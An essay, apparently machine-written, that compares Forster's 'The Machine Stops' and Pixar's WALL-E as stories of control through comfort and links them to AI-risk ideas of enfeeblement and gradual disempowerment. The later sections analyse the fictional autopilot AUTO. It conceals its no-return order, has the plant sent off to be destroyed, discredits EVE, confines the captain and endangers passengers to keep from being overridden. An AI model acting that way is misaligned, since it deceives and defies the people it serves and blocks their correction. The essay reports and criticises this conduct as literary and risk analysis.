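# Control through comfort in "The Machine Stops" and WALL-E

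## The two stories and the fear they express

The English novelist E. M. Forster published the short story "The Machine Stops" in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909, and Pixar released the animated film *WALL-E* in June 2008. In both, machines look after people so thoroughly that the people can no longer look after themselves or leave. Researchers who write about the risks of artificial intelligence have used both works as shorthand for the fear that people might hand over their work, their decisions and finally their abilities to machines that treat them well.

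### The plots

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is set in a future where almost all of humanity lives underground, one person to a room. The Machine, which spans the world, supplies air, food, medicine, music and company at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music to an audience she never meets, is content there. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, begs her to visit because he wants to speak to her "not through the wearisome Machine". When she does, he tells her that he climbed an old ventilation shaft to the surface without a permit, and that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, dragged him back down. He now faces Homelessness, or expulsion to the surface, which nearly everyone believes is certain death. He also claims to have seen a woman living there. Vashti decides he is mad and goes home. Years later the Machine begins to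 fail. Sighs interrupt the music and the bath water starts to stink, and people complain, then get used to both. Beds stop appearing when people call for them. One day the whole communication system goes dead without warning, and the light and air start to go too. In a tunnel full of bodies, Vashti and Kuno kiss and talk with no apparatus between them, and he tells her that people are still alive on the surface before they both die.

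*WALL-E* opens in 2805 on an Earth buried in rubbish. Seven hundred years earlier, a corporation called Buy n Large shipped everyone off the planet in giant starships and left robots behind to clean up. One of them, a trash compactor named WALL-E, still works. He finds a green seedling, shows it to EVE, a probe robot searching for plant life, and clings to the rocket that takes her back to her ship, the Axiom. The passengers there ride in hoverchairs, with screens in front of their faces, while robots bring them whatever they want. They have grown so fat and weak that they cannot get back into their chairs if they fall out. The seedling proves that Earth can support life again, and Captain McCrea discovers that placing it in a device on the ship will send them home. AUTO, the ship's autopilot, secretly follows Directive A113, an old order never to return. It has already told another robot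 to get rid of the plant, and when the captain insists on going back, it confines him to his quarters. McCrea tricks AUTO, struggles to his feet and switches it off by hand. EVE gets the plant into the device, and the passengers take their first steps on Earth.

### Where the stories came from

Forster meant his story as a reply to H. G. Wells, the most famous English writer about the future at the time. LitCharts' study guide *The Machine Stops* quotes Forster's introduction to a later collection, where he called the story "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H.G. Wells". NYU's *The Machine Stops*, a short entry for readers in medicine, uses the stronger word "counterblast".

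Neither phrase names the book, and commentators have made different guesses. LitCharts suggests *The Time Machine* or *A Modern Utopia* (1905). Glenn (2015), in *Radium Age 100 (39)*, picks *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), whose Londoners live in a many-layered underground society with a vast rail network. The setting fits Glenn's choice better, but the word "heaven" fits *A Modern Utopia*, which Wells offered as a place worth living in. *The Time Machine* looks like the weakest candidate, since the pretty, idle people of its far future are kept as livestock. Whichever book Forster had in mind, his answer to it does not rely on doubting that the machinery would work. For most of the story it works very well, and Vashti complains about little besides the size of her bed.

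Critics were slow to appreciate "The Machine Stops". Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* reports that K. W. Gransden found it "the longest and most tedious of the stories" in 1962, and that Alan Wilde thought it too schematic and didactic in 1965. Science fiction readers were kinder, and the anthology *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame* included it in 1973. The story drew new attention during the 2020 lockdowns because Vashti lives alone in one room and works by video call.

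*WALL-E* began with the robot. Over lunch in 1994, before *Toy Story* was finished, Andrew Stanton and other Pixar writers wondered what would happen if mankind left Earth and somebody forgot to turn off the last machine. Stanton returned to the idea in 2002 and had most of the robot's story long before he knew what to do with the humans. In an early version, the humans were boneless, legless, see-through green creatures called "Gels", who had a royal family, spoke gibberish and no longer knew they were human. They were also tyrants, and WALL-E was going to start a slave revolt of robots against them.

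The Gels owed their shape to James Hicks, a physiologist at the University of California, Irvine, who lectured the crew for more than two hours on what long weightlessness does to a body. UCI News' *‘WALL-E' and the professor* gives his figures as a loss of 1 percent of bone density a month and 2 percent of muscle mass a week. After 700 years of that, Hicks concluded, people would "look like blobs". (At 2 percent a week, a muscle shrinks to about a third of its size in one year, so the extrapolation shouldn't be taken too literally.) In CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, Stanton recalled saying "Oh my gosh. That's perfect!" when he heard that experts on long space flights worried about astronauts turning into a big blob.

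The jelly people proved too bizarre to keep. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’* (2008), Stanton says that about a year and a half in, he rethought them as "big babies", on the idea that nature gave them no reason to grow up. The musician Peter Gabriel had told him the scientific word for this, neoteny, which means keeping juvenile features into adulthood.

The explanation for the passengers' bodies changed along with their design. Hicks had described what happens without gravity, but he noticed that the finished Axiom seems to have gravity, because people fall off their chairs. By the time of the release, Stanton was attributing the passengers' condition to their comfort. He told the Christian magazine WORLD that he had imagined people with food and health care provided and "nothing but a perpetual vacation", whose relationships had all become indirect as a result. At a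 test screening, he felt that half the audience expected these people to die out soon after landing, so Pixar added an end-credits sequence that continues their story more hopefully. The film earned $532.5 million and won the Academy Award for Best Animated Feature.

Stanton repeatedly told interviewers that his theme was "irrational love defeats life's programming", and he denied having an environmental message or a point to make about obesity. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the film as his warning about AI risk. He needed a habit that would keep his characters apart and happened to choose technology. "You could put anything in there", he said in an interview published by Movie Mom.

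### Deskilling, enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

The fear that readers take from these stories is really several fears, and they need separate names.

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that used to exercise it. For example, a driver follows a navigation app to work for five years, then cannot find the way when her phone is dead. She has lost a skill, but she still decides where she works, when she leaves and whether to buy a map.

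*Enfeeblement* is a general loss of competence, purpose and self-direction in people who depend on machines. Someone who lets an app choose their meals, answer friends' messages and plan their weekends, and after some years has no opinion about any of it, is partly enfeebled. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, defines "human enfeeblement" more plainly as people becoming "physically or mentally weaker" because AI systems help them or interfere with them. This definition includes physical decline, so it applies to the passengers in the Axiom's hoverchairs.

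*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that humanity could lose influence over its economy, culture and states step by step, without any machine seizing power. The essay *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts this with a "cataclysmic coup", since people would give up their influence slowly and steadily, and no single day would count as the day they lost it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, describes the route as the gradual integration of AI into the economy and politics. This can happen on a small scale at a bank. The clerk who takes a loan application may be an excellent judge of borrowers, but if software scores the application and the clerk has no authority to overrule the score, the clerk's judgment no longer affects the decision. The hypothesis concerns what would follow if ministries, companies and newspapers all worked this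 way.

People can therefore lose either skill or power without losing the other. A president who has forgotten how to drive is still president. When a country is occupied, its engineers, farmers and lawyers are as good at their jobs as before, but the country no longer governs itself.

This matters in practice because the warning signs differ. ARCHES recommends that societies monitor attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health, so that somebody would notice a widespread decline. Such measurements would give early warning of a population becoming like the passengers of the Axiom, but they would detect nothing wrong at the bank.

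### How the stories entered writing about AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, used Forster's story to explain enfeeblement in a 2020 podcast interview about his book *Human Compatible*, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. Much of the book is about machines that pursue the wrong objective, but enfeeblement can arise even when machines do what their owners want. Russell called the story "a pretty good exploration of this". The Machine looks after everyone, nobody has a useful job, and people pass the time giving and hearing lectures. Forster, he joked, "invented the MOOC in 1909" (a MOOC is an online course open to anyone). He called such a future "another disaster", alongside nuclear war and climate catastrophe, and worried that people would lose the incentive to learn once skills were no longer needed.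 The disaster he has in mind is already present in Vashti's ordinary life while the Machine still works, and his argument does not involve its collapse.

In 2023 several news outlets reported that a list of AI dangers cited *WALL-E*. The wording goes back to half a sentence in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to thinking about existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The paper lists eight "speculative hazards", from weaponization to power-seeking. One is enfeeblement, which can occur if "know-how erodes by delegating increasingly many important functions to machines". Humanity then loses the ability to govern itself and becomes completely dependent on machines, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E".

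In that one sentence, deskilling leads to enfeeblement and enfeeblement to a loss of power. In a longer appendix entry, which doesn't mention the film, the loss of control comes first. Organisations cede control to AI systems to keep up with an accelerating world, and people become economically irrelevant, have little reason to learn anything, and then grow feeble. *WALL-E* fits the appendix's sequence better, because the autopilots received their order in 2110, near the start of the voyage, when the passengers, who weren't told about it, were presumably still fit enough to object.

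Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group whose website brought the comparison to a much larger audience. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that on 30 May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported it. Press coverage then drew on the Center's list of disaster scenarios. A report on OODA Loop quoted the entry on enfeeblement, in which humans become dependent on AI in a way "similar to the scenario portrayed in the film Wall-E", and TechSpot repeated the comparison. The cautious "not unlike scenarios" had become "similar to the scenario", and the version that newspaper readers saw no longer mentioned the loss of self-government.

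The word "enfeeblement" has since appeared in several overviews of AI risk, which classify it differently. The Center for AI Safety, in an overview of AI risks, treats it as a product of competition, in which businesses replace human labour because their rivals do, and people end up depending on AI for basic needs. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of published risks, has separate entries for overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, and lists becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under the second. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class enfeeblement as a systemic risk, meaning a harm that emerges from collective dynamics and does not require any single AI system to behave badly.

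*The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (2022) treats the passengers as an example of over-reliance on technology and partly blames their condition on laziness, which is harsher than anything Stanton said about them. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) turns scenes from science fiction into test questions about robot behaviour. In its *WALL-E* question, a robot finds a green sprout in a boot and must choose whether to look after it, ignore it or crush it. Human respondents chose to look after it, as WALL-E does, and so did Google's Gemini model when given a written "robot constitution". The question is a reasonable test of whether a robot will protect a plant, but it does not address what protection does to people.

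Ordinary viewers connected the two works almost at once. On 1 July 2008, four days after the film opened in the United States, *Only Connect*, a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, said that Forster had reached the film's message long before. It quoted a comparison of the two works that listed the screens, the automated chairs and a humanity "fat and sessile thanks to automated systems that serve their every need". The likeness may well be accidental, since Stanton does not mention Forster in his interviews with CinemaBlend and Movie Mom, where he names Aldous Huxley and several films, including *2001* and *Silent Running*.

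The system breaks down only in Forster's story, where people die as a result, so the quoted comparison is wrong to end by claiming that the systems break down in both. In WALL-E, the Axiom has kept its passengers alive and comfortable for 700 years, and AUTO does exactly what its order requires until McCrea turns it off.

The larger difference between the two works is who, if anyone, is in charge. Forster's Machine has no voice and no plan. Vashti can pray to it but cannot question it, and the Central Committee publishes its rules and announces changes that the Committee does not really direct. AUTO is a single agent under orders. It speaks and keeps a secret, and the captain can argue with it and deceive it. Once he switches it off, the ship can go home that day, whereas Kuno has no such switch to look for. Writers who cite *WALL-E* as an example of enfeeblement refer to its passengers but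 leave out AUTO. The harm that Grey and Segerie describe involves no misbehaving system, so it is much closer to Forster's story.

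## How Forster's Machine comes to control the people it serves

Forster sets his story long after the Machine has spread over the whole earth, and he never narrates how people came under its control. Readers have to infer this from Vashti's habits, her quarrel with Kuno and a few pages of history near the end. These details can be arranged into six steps, from a button for every want to the killing of strong babies. The order is more logical than chronological, because some of the violence seems to be very old.

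### A button for every want

Vashti's room holds an armchair and a reading desk, and everything else arrives when she presses a button. She has buttons for clothing and literature, and one that raises a basin of imitation marble from the floor, full of warm deodorised liquid. Her chair carries her about, and she can call any of the several thousand people she knows. If she is hot, has indigestion or can't think of a word, she can look up which button to press in the Book of the Machine, a manual from the Central Committee.

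The effects on Vashti look small at first. When her son Kuno breaks off their first call, she feels lonely, then turns on the light, sees all her buttons, cheers up and stops missing him. Later she sets out to visit him, but the tunnel outside her door frightens her and she tells him that she isn't well. Kuno telegraphs her doctor, and an enormous apparatus drops out of the ceiling, lays a stethoscope on her heart and cools her forehead. She lies "powerless" and drinks her medicine. She is frightened rather than ill, and nobody has asked whether she wants treatment.

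All this service gives Vashti no leisure. She can spare Kuno only five minutes before a ten-minute lecture, and when she switches off her isolation after three minutes, she faces a backlog of bells and questions. Paul March-Russell, in *When the Machine Stops*, points out that people in the story have less time of their own as they pass more tasks to the Machine. This helps the Machine control them, because people who are always busy are unlikely to consider whether they would rather live differently.

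### A bed of the wrong size

Vashti dislikes her bed, which is too large for her. But every bed on earth has the same dimensions, and a second size would mean vast alterations to the Machine, so she accepts it. The buttons give her what she wants, but here she has to adjust her wants to what the Machine provides. Nobody has been cruel to her, and the reasoning behind the single size isn't bad.

The same reasoning applies to larger matters. Young men leave the public nurseries for rooms that deaths have left empty, anywhere in the world. Kuno visited his mother until the Machine assigned him a room on the other side of the earth. A numbered paragraph in the Book ends parents' duties at the moment of birth. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after a lecture goes badly, but the Machine always refuses because deaths must not outnumber births. Empty air-ships fly on schedule because running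 them is easier than stopping them.

*The Machine Must Be Stopped* (Titi, 2025) cites the critic Doris Meyers's point that people built the Machine to make life comfortable and then had to adjust themselves to its limitations. The adjustment may not go very deep, since the attendant on Vashti's air-ship seems to have become a little rough and original just from having to speak to passengers face to face. When Vashti swerves away from a sunbeam, the attendant puts out a hand to steady her. People no longer touch one another, so Vashti is outraged, and the attendant apologises for not having let her fall.

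### Good enough

During that first call, Vashti fancies that her son looks sad. She can't be sure, because the Machine does not transmit "nuances of expression". It gives only a general idea of a person, which she considers good enough for all practical purposes. The narrator compares the missing nuances to the bloom on a grape, which the makers of artificial fruit leave off. Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, an evolutionary reading of the story, points out that if a general idea were really enough, Vashti would not wonder whether her son was sad. She still looks for the nuances the screen leaves out, though she has learned to think of them as impractical.

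A substitute does little harm to somebody who still compares it with the original. Kuno does, and he complains that he sees something like his mother in the plate but does not see her. Vashti has stopped comparing, and the originals now repel her, so the Machine does not need to lock her in. On the journey to Kuno, she dislikes the smell of the airship and the sunlight that almost touches her face. She hides the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece behind a metal blind because they give her no ideas. She is too well-bred to shake her son's hand, even when she is standing next to him after two days of travel.

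### How the exits close

When Kuno tells Vashti that he has been outside, she first asks why he shouldn't go. Visiting the surface is legal and requires only a respirator and an Egression-permit. She had begged him not to go, but only because spiritually minded people don't do it. The critic Caporaletti, whom Titi quotes, calls the surface a "place of non-desire" rather than a forbidden one.

Kuno tells Vashti that he went to the surface without a permit, by "a way of my own". The phrase means nothing to her, and he has to repeat it. When she understands, she whispers that it would be wrong, and she is shocked when he asks why. So his offence is going without permission. Kuno partly shares her feeling. When he walked along a railway tunnel looking for a way out, he was less afraid of the live rail than of doing something "not contemplated by the Machine".

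A permit looks like a guarantee that people may leave. It also turns leaving into one more service, and whoever supplies a service can stop supplying it. Some years after Kuno's escape, the Central Committee announces the abolition of respirators, and with them the motor vehicles that people used on the surface. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer get at their subjects. They soon find that a lecture on the sea goes down just as well when they compile it from older lectures on the sea. (Near the beginning of the story, Vashti hears one by a man who had put on a respirator and gone to look.)

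Forster places the abolition of respirators in the years after Kuno's adventure, but he says that it expressed tendencies already latent and that people's minds were ready for it. The text therefore doesn't support the description in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"* (Seegert, 2010) of the abolition as the Machine's way of combating other rebels like Kuno. Forster's version is also more disturbing. A ban meant to stop rebels would imply that people still wanted to leave, but in the story so few do that hardly anyone objects.

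### Second-hand ideas and a religion that nobody names

One of the most advanced lecturers justifies the loss. "Beware of first-hand ideas!" he tells his audience. Instead of learning about his subject, the French Revolution, they should learn what he thinks that Enicharmon thought Urizen thought, and so on down a chain that ends with Carlyle and Mirabeau. The audience applauds tremendously after he promises that every generation will add a link, until one arrives that can see the Revolution as it would have happened in the days of the Machine.

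Seegert takes this partly as a jab at academics, which it surely is. It also describes people who have lost the means of checking what they believe. When Kuno insists that people live on the surface, his mother sensibly asks whether any air-ship has detected them and whether any lecturer has dealt with them. He has to answer no to both, and she considers the matter settled. But air-ship passengers keep the blinds down, and lecturers are about to stop going outside altogether, so the lack of reports from either is very weak evidence that the surface is empty. Kuno then says that he has seen the people himself, which is the only direct evidence either of them offers, and she concludes that he is mad.

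The same people also come to worship the Machine. Early in the story Vashti sits up in bed, glances round as if somebody might be watching, kisses the Book three times and feels "the delirium of acquiescence". When Kuno accuses her of beginning to worship the Machine she is furious, because she is "most advanced" and believes that religion no longer exists. After the famous lecture, people who have worshipped in private begin to talk about the peace of handling the Book and the ecstasy of pressing a button, however unimportant. Prayers appear in the Book and grow longer with each edition. People pray to the lifts, the screens or the Mending Apparatus, and ask their favourite part to intercede with the whole Machine. Everybody avoids the word "religion", and in theory the Machine is still a tool.

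Jonsson points out that an incomplete manual like the Book can still help people, but becomes dangerous when they treat it as complete and dismiss every other source. According to the Book, nobody can get out except through the official exits, although Kuno has got out another way. When he tells Vashti, she considers it blasphemy rather than an error in the manual that should be corrected.

### The force behind the comfort

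Up to this point nearly everyone has gone along willingly. But in the middle of Kuno's account, the narrator mentions almost in passing that it is a demerit to be muscular. Infants are examined at birth, and all who promise undue strength are destroyed, though Forster doesn't say by whom. The narrator then defends the practice in the voice of the age, saying it would have been "no true kindness" to let an athlete live, because he would have yearned for trees to climb and rivers to bathe in. As with the bed, people's bodies must be uniform because their accommodation cannot vary.

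Kuno has a certain physical strength, but he somehow survived the examination at birth, after which infants who promise to be too strong are destroyed. The Committee has refused his request to be a father because his is not a type that "the Machine desired to hand on". A man of the approved type is on Vashti's air-ship, returning home from Sumatra, where he was sent to propagate the race.

Kuno's escape starts when he paces the platform outside his room until he is tired, and so recovers a sense of near and far. He decides that a place is near only if he can reach it quickly on foot, however fast the train is. He reasons that the workmen who built the city must have had ventilation shafts. He finds one behind the tiles of a railway tunnel and exercises until his arms are strong enough to hold out a pillow for several minutes. Then he climbs a ladder in the dark to a metal stopper about eight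 feet wide and jumps for a handle in the middle, not knowing whether there is one. The air escaping from below blows him and the stopper out onto the grass of Wessex. The outer air makes him bleed, so he lies in a hollow and sips the artificial air that comes up after him. Even this rebellion depends on the Machine's supplies, since he ordered his respirator in the usual way and brought food tablets.

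While Kuno is on the surface, the Mending Apparatus closes the gap in the tunnel. Long white worms then come up the shaft, remove his respirator, wrap around his legs and drag him down along with brushwood and ferns. He screams for help, and when a woman comes, a worm pierces her throat. He wakes in his own room, where friends are asking through the speaking tubes whether he has had any new ideas lately.

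It is hard to tell how much of Kuno's capture is punishment. The worms strip the hollow of everything that moves, and they may take him as just another loose object near a leak. The Central Committee's intent to punish is clearer, because it later threatens him with Homelessness. This would return him to the surface, which he has just been forced to leave, so the threat makes sense only if the Committee objects to his having chosen to go. Vashti thinks that the Machine has been most merciful. She reminds him that people expelled after the Great Rebellion died around the exits, and that their bones remain there "for our edification".

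### Who is in control

The Central Committee does some of the work of a government. It publishes the Book and decides whether Kuno may have a child. Its earliest recorded act was a safety rule against trying to fly round the earth as fast as the sun. An older civilisation had tried this, with horrible accidents, and the Committee, then "rising into prominence", made it a crime. The penalty was Homelessness, which means death, so the Committee was already using the threat of death to keep people safe.

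Forster nevertheless says that only someone with a very narrow view would credit the Committee with ending respirators or bringing back religion. It announced these changes, but it caused them no more than the kings of the imperial age caused war. It yielded to "some invincible pressure" whose source nobody knew, then a new pressure followed, and people called this progress. The Committee therefore has great power over Kuno but very little over where his society is going. It also seems no better informed than anyone else. The better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours', and nobody alive understands the whole Machine, which will prove fatal when it needs repair.

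Kuno blames the Machine itself for its control over people. He says they created it to do their will but cannot make it do their will now, and that it would let them die if it could work without them. The narrator instead says that humanity, "in its desire for comfort, had over-reached itself", and that each big change expressed something people already half wanted. On this account, people's habits adjust to whatever the system supplies, and the Committee then announces what those habits have been tending towards. The narrator's explanation fits the scenes better, since Vashti kisses the Book without being ordered to, years before the prayers appear. Glenn finds it unclear who programs the Machine and adds that the Machine programs most people, and both can be true without anyone having planned the control.

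Nobody controls the Machine, so nobody can answer a complaint. When Vashti objects to a fault in her music and asks how to reach the Central Committee, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus tells her that she must complain through it. Later, when things get worse, people decide that someone must be trying to make himself king, which would at least give them somebody to punish.

### Tocqueville's gentle guardians

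Some seventy years earlier, the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville had described a similar condition, without machinery, in *Democracy In America*. He was asking what sort of despotism democratic nations have to fear, and found that the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit. He pictures many equal and similar people, each living apart and a stranger to the rest. Above them stands "an immense and tutelary power" that supplies their necessities, facilitates their pleasures and manages their principal concerns. It would resemble a parent if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood". It seldom forces them to act, but it constantly restrains them from acting through a network of small, uniform rules, until their will has grown soft. Vashti could illustrate this account, since the narrator introduces her as a "swaddled lump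 of flesh" and she looks up her travel arrangements on page 1367 of a rule book.

Tocqueville was inclined to think that people need a say in the minor details of life even more than in the great decisions. Subjection in minor affairs happens every day and to everyone. It never provokes resistance, but it thwarts people so often that they stop using their will. Eventually they lose the great decisions too, because people who have lost the habit of governing themselves cannot choose good governors. Vashti's bed is a minor affair of this kind, and nobody would rebel over it. But by the time the authorities take away the respirators, people have spent their lives letting such things go.

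Forster's Machine is more violent than the government Tocqueville predicted. Tocqueville expected rulers to be "guardians" rather than tyrants. He allowed that democratic governments might become cruel in moments of great excitement or danger, but thought such crises would be rare and brief, whereas under the Machine killing infants is routine. Tocqueville's guardians are also elected, while Forster never mentions an election. Tocqueville thought people would console themselves for their loss of independence by reflecting that they had chosen their guardians. He considered the same powers in unaccountable hands to be by far the worst case.

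Tocqueville also proposed remedies: local bodies of private citizens, voluntary associations, a free press, and courts that must hear complaints from even the humblest person. Vashti's complaint about her music gets no such hearing, and although she knows several thousand people, she belongs to no association that could take it up. Most of these remedies require people to act together, which is difficult when they live in private rooms, even though screens keep them in touch.

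### Whether comfort alone would have been enough

Comfort is only part of how the Machine controls people. If it were enough to control them, nobody would need to kill strong babies. Readers commonly take the moral to be that comfort enslaves, and Titi blames complacency. Titi also quotes Meyers's view that physical comfort is "part of what keeps people imprisoned", but the qualification "part" usually gets too little attention.

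Comfort alone doesn't explain why most people in "The Machine Stops" are contented. Some people once fought the system in the Great Rebellion, despite its comforts, and the authorities drove them out to die. Forster doesn't explain what the rebellion was about. Infants who seem likely to grow too strong are killed at birth, and the Committee refuses to let men like Kuno become fathers. Because the discontented have been removed over a long period, the contentment of those who remain is poor evidence of how comfort would affect an ordinary population.

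Jonsson reaches a similar conclusion from biology. She argues that the people under the Machine are still mostly like us. Kuno builds muscle fairly quickly, some of the outcasts survive on the surface, and Vashti secretly feels there was something special about each of her children. If people had biologically adapted to life in the cells, nobody would have to preach against direct experience or select which infants live. She infers that their way of life is more a cultural adaptation than a biological one.

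The cruelty in the story shapes who is alive to enjoy the comforts the Machine provides, even though it may well have come from Forster's quarrel with H. G. Wells. Seamus Flaherty argued in a 2020 article that Forster conceived the story as a critique of *A Modern Utopia* and answered that book at almost every level, which strengthens the case that it was the "heaven" Forster had in mind. According to Flaherty, Forster's targets for parody included Wells's state intervention in the family, his advocacy of euthanasia and his policy of expulsion.

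Comfort accounts for much of the Machine's control. The violence touches few people directly, and the narrator mentions no threat when the respirators disappear. Homelessness, the main threat, also depends on comfort for its force, because it terrifies people who cannot breathe the outer air or believe they can't. Seegert compares the Machine to an iron lung, because those who dislike it are free to go up to the surface and suffocate. The threat does not frighten Kuno, who has been to the surface and seen someone living there. When his mother warns him that it will end in Homelessness, he says "I wish it would". Comfort keeps most people from wanting to leave and makes it easy to frighten the few who do, but the system still has a way of dealing with those it cannot frighten. The story gives much weaker support to the idea that kindness alone could achieve this control.

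### What the critics dispute

Critics disagree about what these people have lost. Kuno would say they have lost the body. His motto is "Man is the measure", and he means it physically, with feet as the measure of distance and hands as the measure of ownership. *The Horror of Direct Experience* (Berger, 2020) follows him, largely setting the technology aside to ask what becomes of the body that people leave behind when they go online. Seegert also puts the body at the centre but doubts that Forster's philosophy of it is sound. Forster seems to treat touch as direct contact, and Seegert asks why touch should be more authentic than a screen if the body is itself a kind of interface.

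Forster perhaps did not need the philosophical point that touch is unmediated. According to Engelsberg Ideas, he wrote in 1930 that the only theme he found worthwhile was "two people pulling each other into salvation". Touch matters at the end of the story because a mother and son are at last paying attention to each other, which is true even if skin is a medium like any other.

Other critics focus on desire. Jonsson notes a line of recent work on Forster's suppressed homosexuality, to which Pordzik (2010), *Closet Fantasies and the Future of Desire*, belongs, judging by its title. Readings about desire draw attention to details that readings about technology tend to skip, such as the refusal of Kuno's request to become a father, the man who travels to Sumatra to breed, and Kuno's complaint that the Machine has "narrowed down love to a carnal act". The authorities decide who may reproduce,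 and custom makes ordinary touch indecent.

March-Russell (2005) wrote in *'Imagine if you can'* that the citizens "have exchanged imagination for ideas", a line that Seegert quotes with approval. The best evidence is a comic scene in which Kuno describes four big stars with three more in the middle and three hanging below, which he thinks look like a man with a belt and a sword. Without knowing it, he has reinvented Orion. His mother grants that the idea is original, but she can't see the man herself. A few minutes later she tells her friends she has just heard that four stars and three in the middle are like a man, and says she doubts there is much in it. If March-Russell is right, this would help explain why so few people miss the respirators, since people can't miss a way out unless they can imagine somewhere to go.

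The critics also disagree about whether Forster blames the technology or the people who stopped questioning it. Gorman Beauchamp, as Seegert summarises him, reads the Machine as an autonomous force that has escaped its makers' control and gained "sovereignty through dependency". Titi blames the people for their complacency. Jonsson thinks Forster blames the wrong thing. In his closing lament, Forster writes that humanity is dying "strangled in the garments that he had woven", and that the garment was heavenly only while people could take it off at will. Jonsson replies that people have never been able to take it off, because they have depended on tools at least since they learned to control fire. Even Robinson Crusoe fetched his tools from the wreck. She blames a sealed and inflexible system whose inhabitants have adapted themselves to their tools more than they have adapted the tools to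 the world outside.

The text gives some support to each side. Kuno says that the Machine has robbed people of the sense of space, but he also reminds his mother that men made it. The narrator mostly blames humanity, which wove the garment and wanted the comfort. Yet complacency can't be the whole explanation, because Kuno asks questions and the Committee threatens him with death for acting on them. Jonsson's diagnosis best explains both facts. It also preserves what is right about the image of the garment, if taking the garment off means being able to alter the system or do without part of it. By that standard, things had already gone wrong when Vashti could no longer have a smaller bed, well before the abolition of respirators.

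## Why AUTO refuses to let the passengers go home

AUTO keeps the passengers in space because it is still enforcing Directive A113 in 2805. Shelby Forthright, the head of Buy n Large, issued the directive in 2110. AUTO is not the reason the passengers live in chairs. In Forster's story, by contrast, nobody can say who decided that people should live underground.

### The services and the autopilot

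Buy n Large designed the services that keep people seated. Typeset in the Future's *WALL·E*, a study of the film's design, lists robots with one menial job each, including a massagebot, a nannybot and a typingbot that only presses keys when somebody approaches the captain's lift. Hoverchairs follow blue lines of light on the floor, and robots follow white ones. Holographic advertisements crowd the coach deck, where the ceiling screen shows a false sky with a Buy n Large sun. When Captain McCrea finds at half past twelve that he has missed his morning announcements, he winds the sky back to half past nine.

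Nobody forbids the passengers to stand up or ask where the ship is going, but their chairs only follow marked lines, and they have little reason to look past their screens. Two passengers, John and Mary, notice their surroundings only after they run into WALL-E. The company may not have meant to hold anyone captive. It expected people to be away for about five years, after which most of them could probably still have walked off the ship, but the same services ran for seven hundred years.

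AUTO has no visible part in these arrangements. It steers the ship and leaves the passengers alone until somebody has the means to go home. For most of the voyage, it seems to have had nothing to enforce. The services helped, because passengers who didn't ask about Earth wouldn't learn that there was an order about it.

### What AUTO does

The Axiom left in 2105 and was to return as soon as a probe proved that Earth could support life. Five years later Forthright decided that the cleanup had failed and sent his directive, but the ship kept its equipment for going home. So in 2805 the Axiom is still sending out probes to look for plants, while its autopilot has orders never to act if they find one.

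When EVE comes back with the plant, McCrea finds her storage compartment empty. AUTO has told GO-4, the first mate robot, to take the plant. EVE blames WALL-E and goes to diagnostics as a faulty probe, so the theft also discredits her. GO-4 hides the plant in an escape pod and sets the pod to self-destruct, but WALL-E gets the plant out before the pod explodes.

EVE then brings the plant to McCrea, who watches her recordings of Earth and decides that people must go back and look after it. AUTO reveals the order only after this. McCrea argues that the order no longer applies because the plant proves that Earth can sustain life. According to TV Tropes' *Characters*, a fan-written guide to the film's cast, AUTO answers "Irrelevant". It insists that humanity will survive on the Axiom, and McCrea replies that he wants to live, not just survive.

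When McCrea tries to override the directive, AUTO gives WALL-E an electric shock, throws him and EVE down a garbage chute and confines McCrea to his quarters. McCrea lures AUTO with a picture of the plant and fights it for control of the ship. AUTO sends steward robots after the rebels and tilts the ship, sending the passengers tumbling. It is now endangering people to enforce an order meant to keep them safe. The struggle ends when McCrea switches the ship to manual control.

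### An order that outlived its reason

Typeset in the Future says that AUTO follows its programming too literally, and this description fits AUTO better than that of a computer that has gone wrong. As TV Tropes points out, the film reverses the usual pattern, because the other robots go beyond their programming while AUTO keeps to its own. AUTO does have the red eye of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Typeset in the Future also calls the two "eerily similar". But HAL killed because it could not reconcile an instruction to lie with a design that required it to report information accurately, and AUTO shows no such conflict.

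Forthright ordered the autopilots to stay away from Earth because it had become too toxic to live on. In 2110 the order and the reason for it called for the same conduct, so nobody watching AUTO could have told which one it was following. The seedling shows that Earth can support life again, which removes the reason for staying away. An autopilot acting on that reason would take the passengers home without waiting for permission, but AUTO keeps following the order and tries to destroy the seedling.

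Nobody revoked the order in 695 years, and AUTO acts as though this silence confirmed it. Forthright's silence was evidence that he still stood by the order only while he was alive and watching Earth, when he could have changed his mind and sent word.

It can be reasonable for an autopilot to keep following a safety order when someone argues against it, because a captain may be mistaken and people can forge evidence. McCrea himself fools AUTO with a picture of the plant. But the risk of forgery only justifies examining the plant, not putting it in a pod that is about to explode.

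### What the plant should have changed

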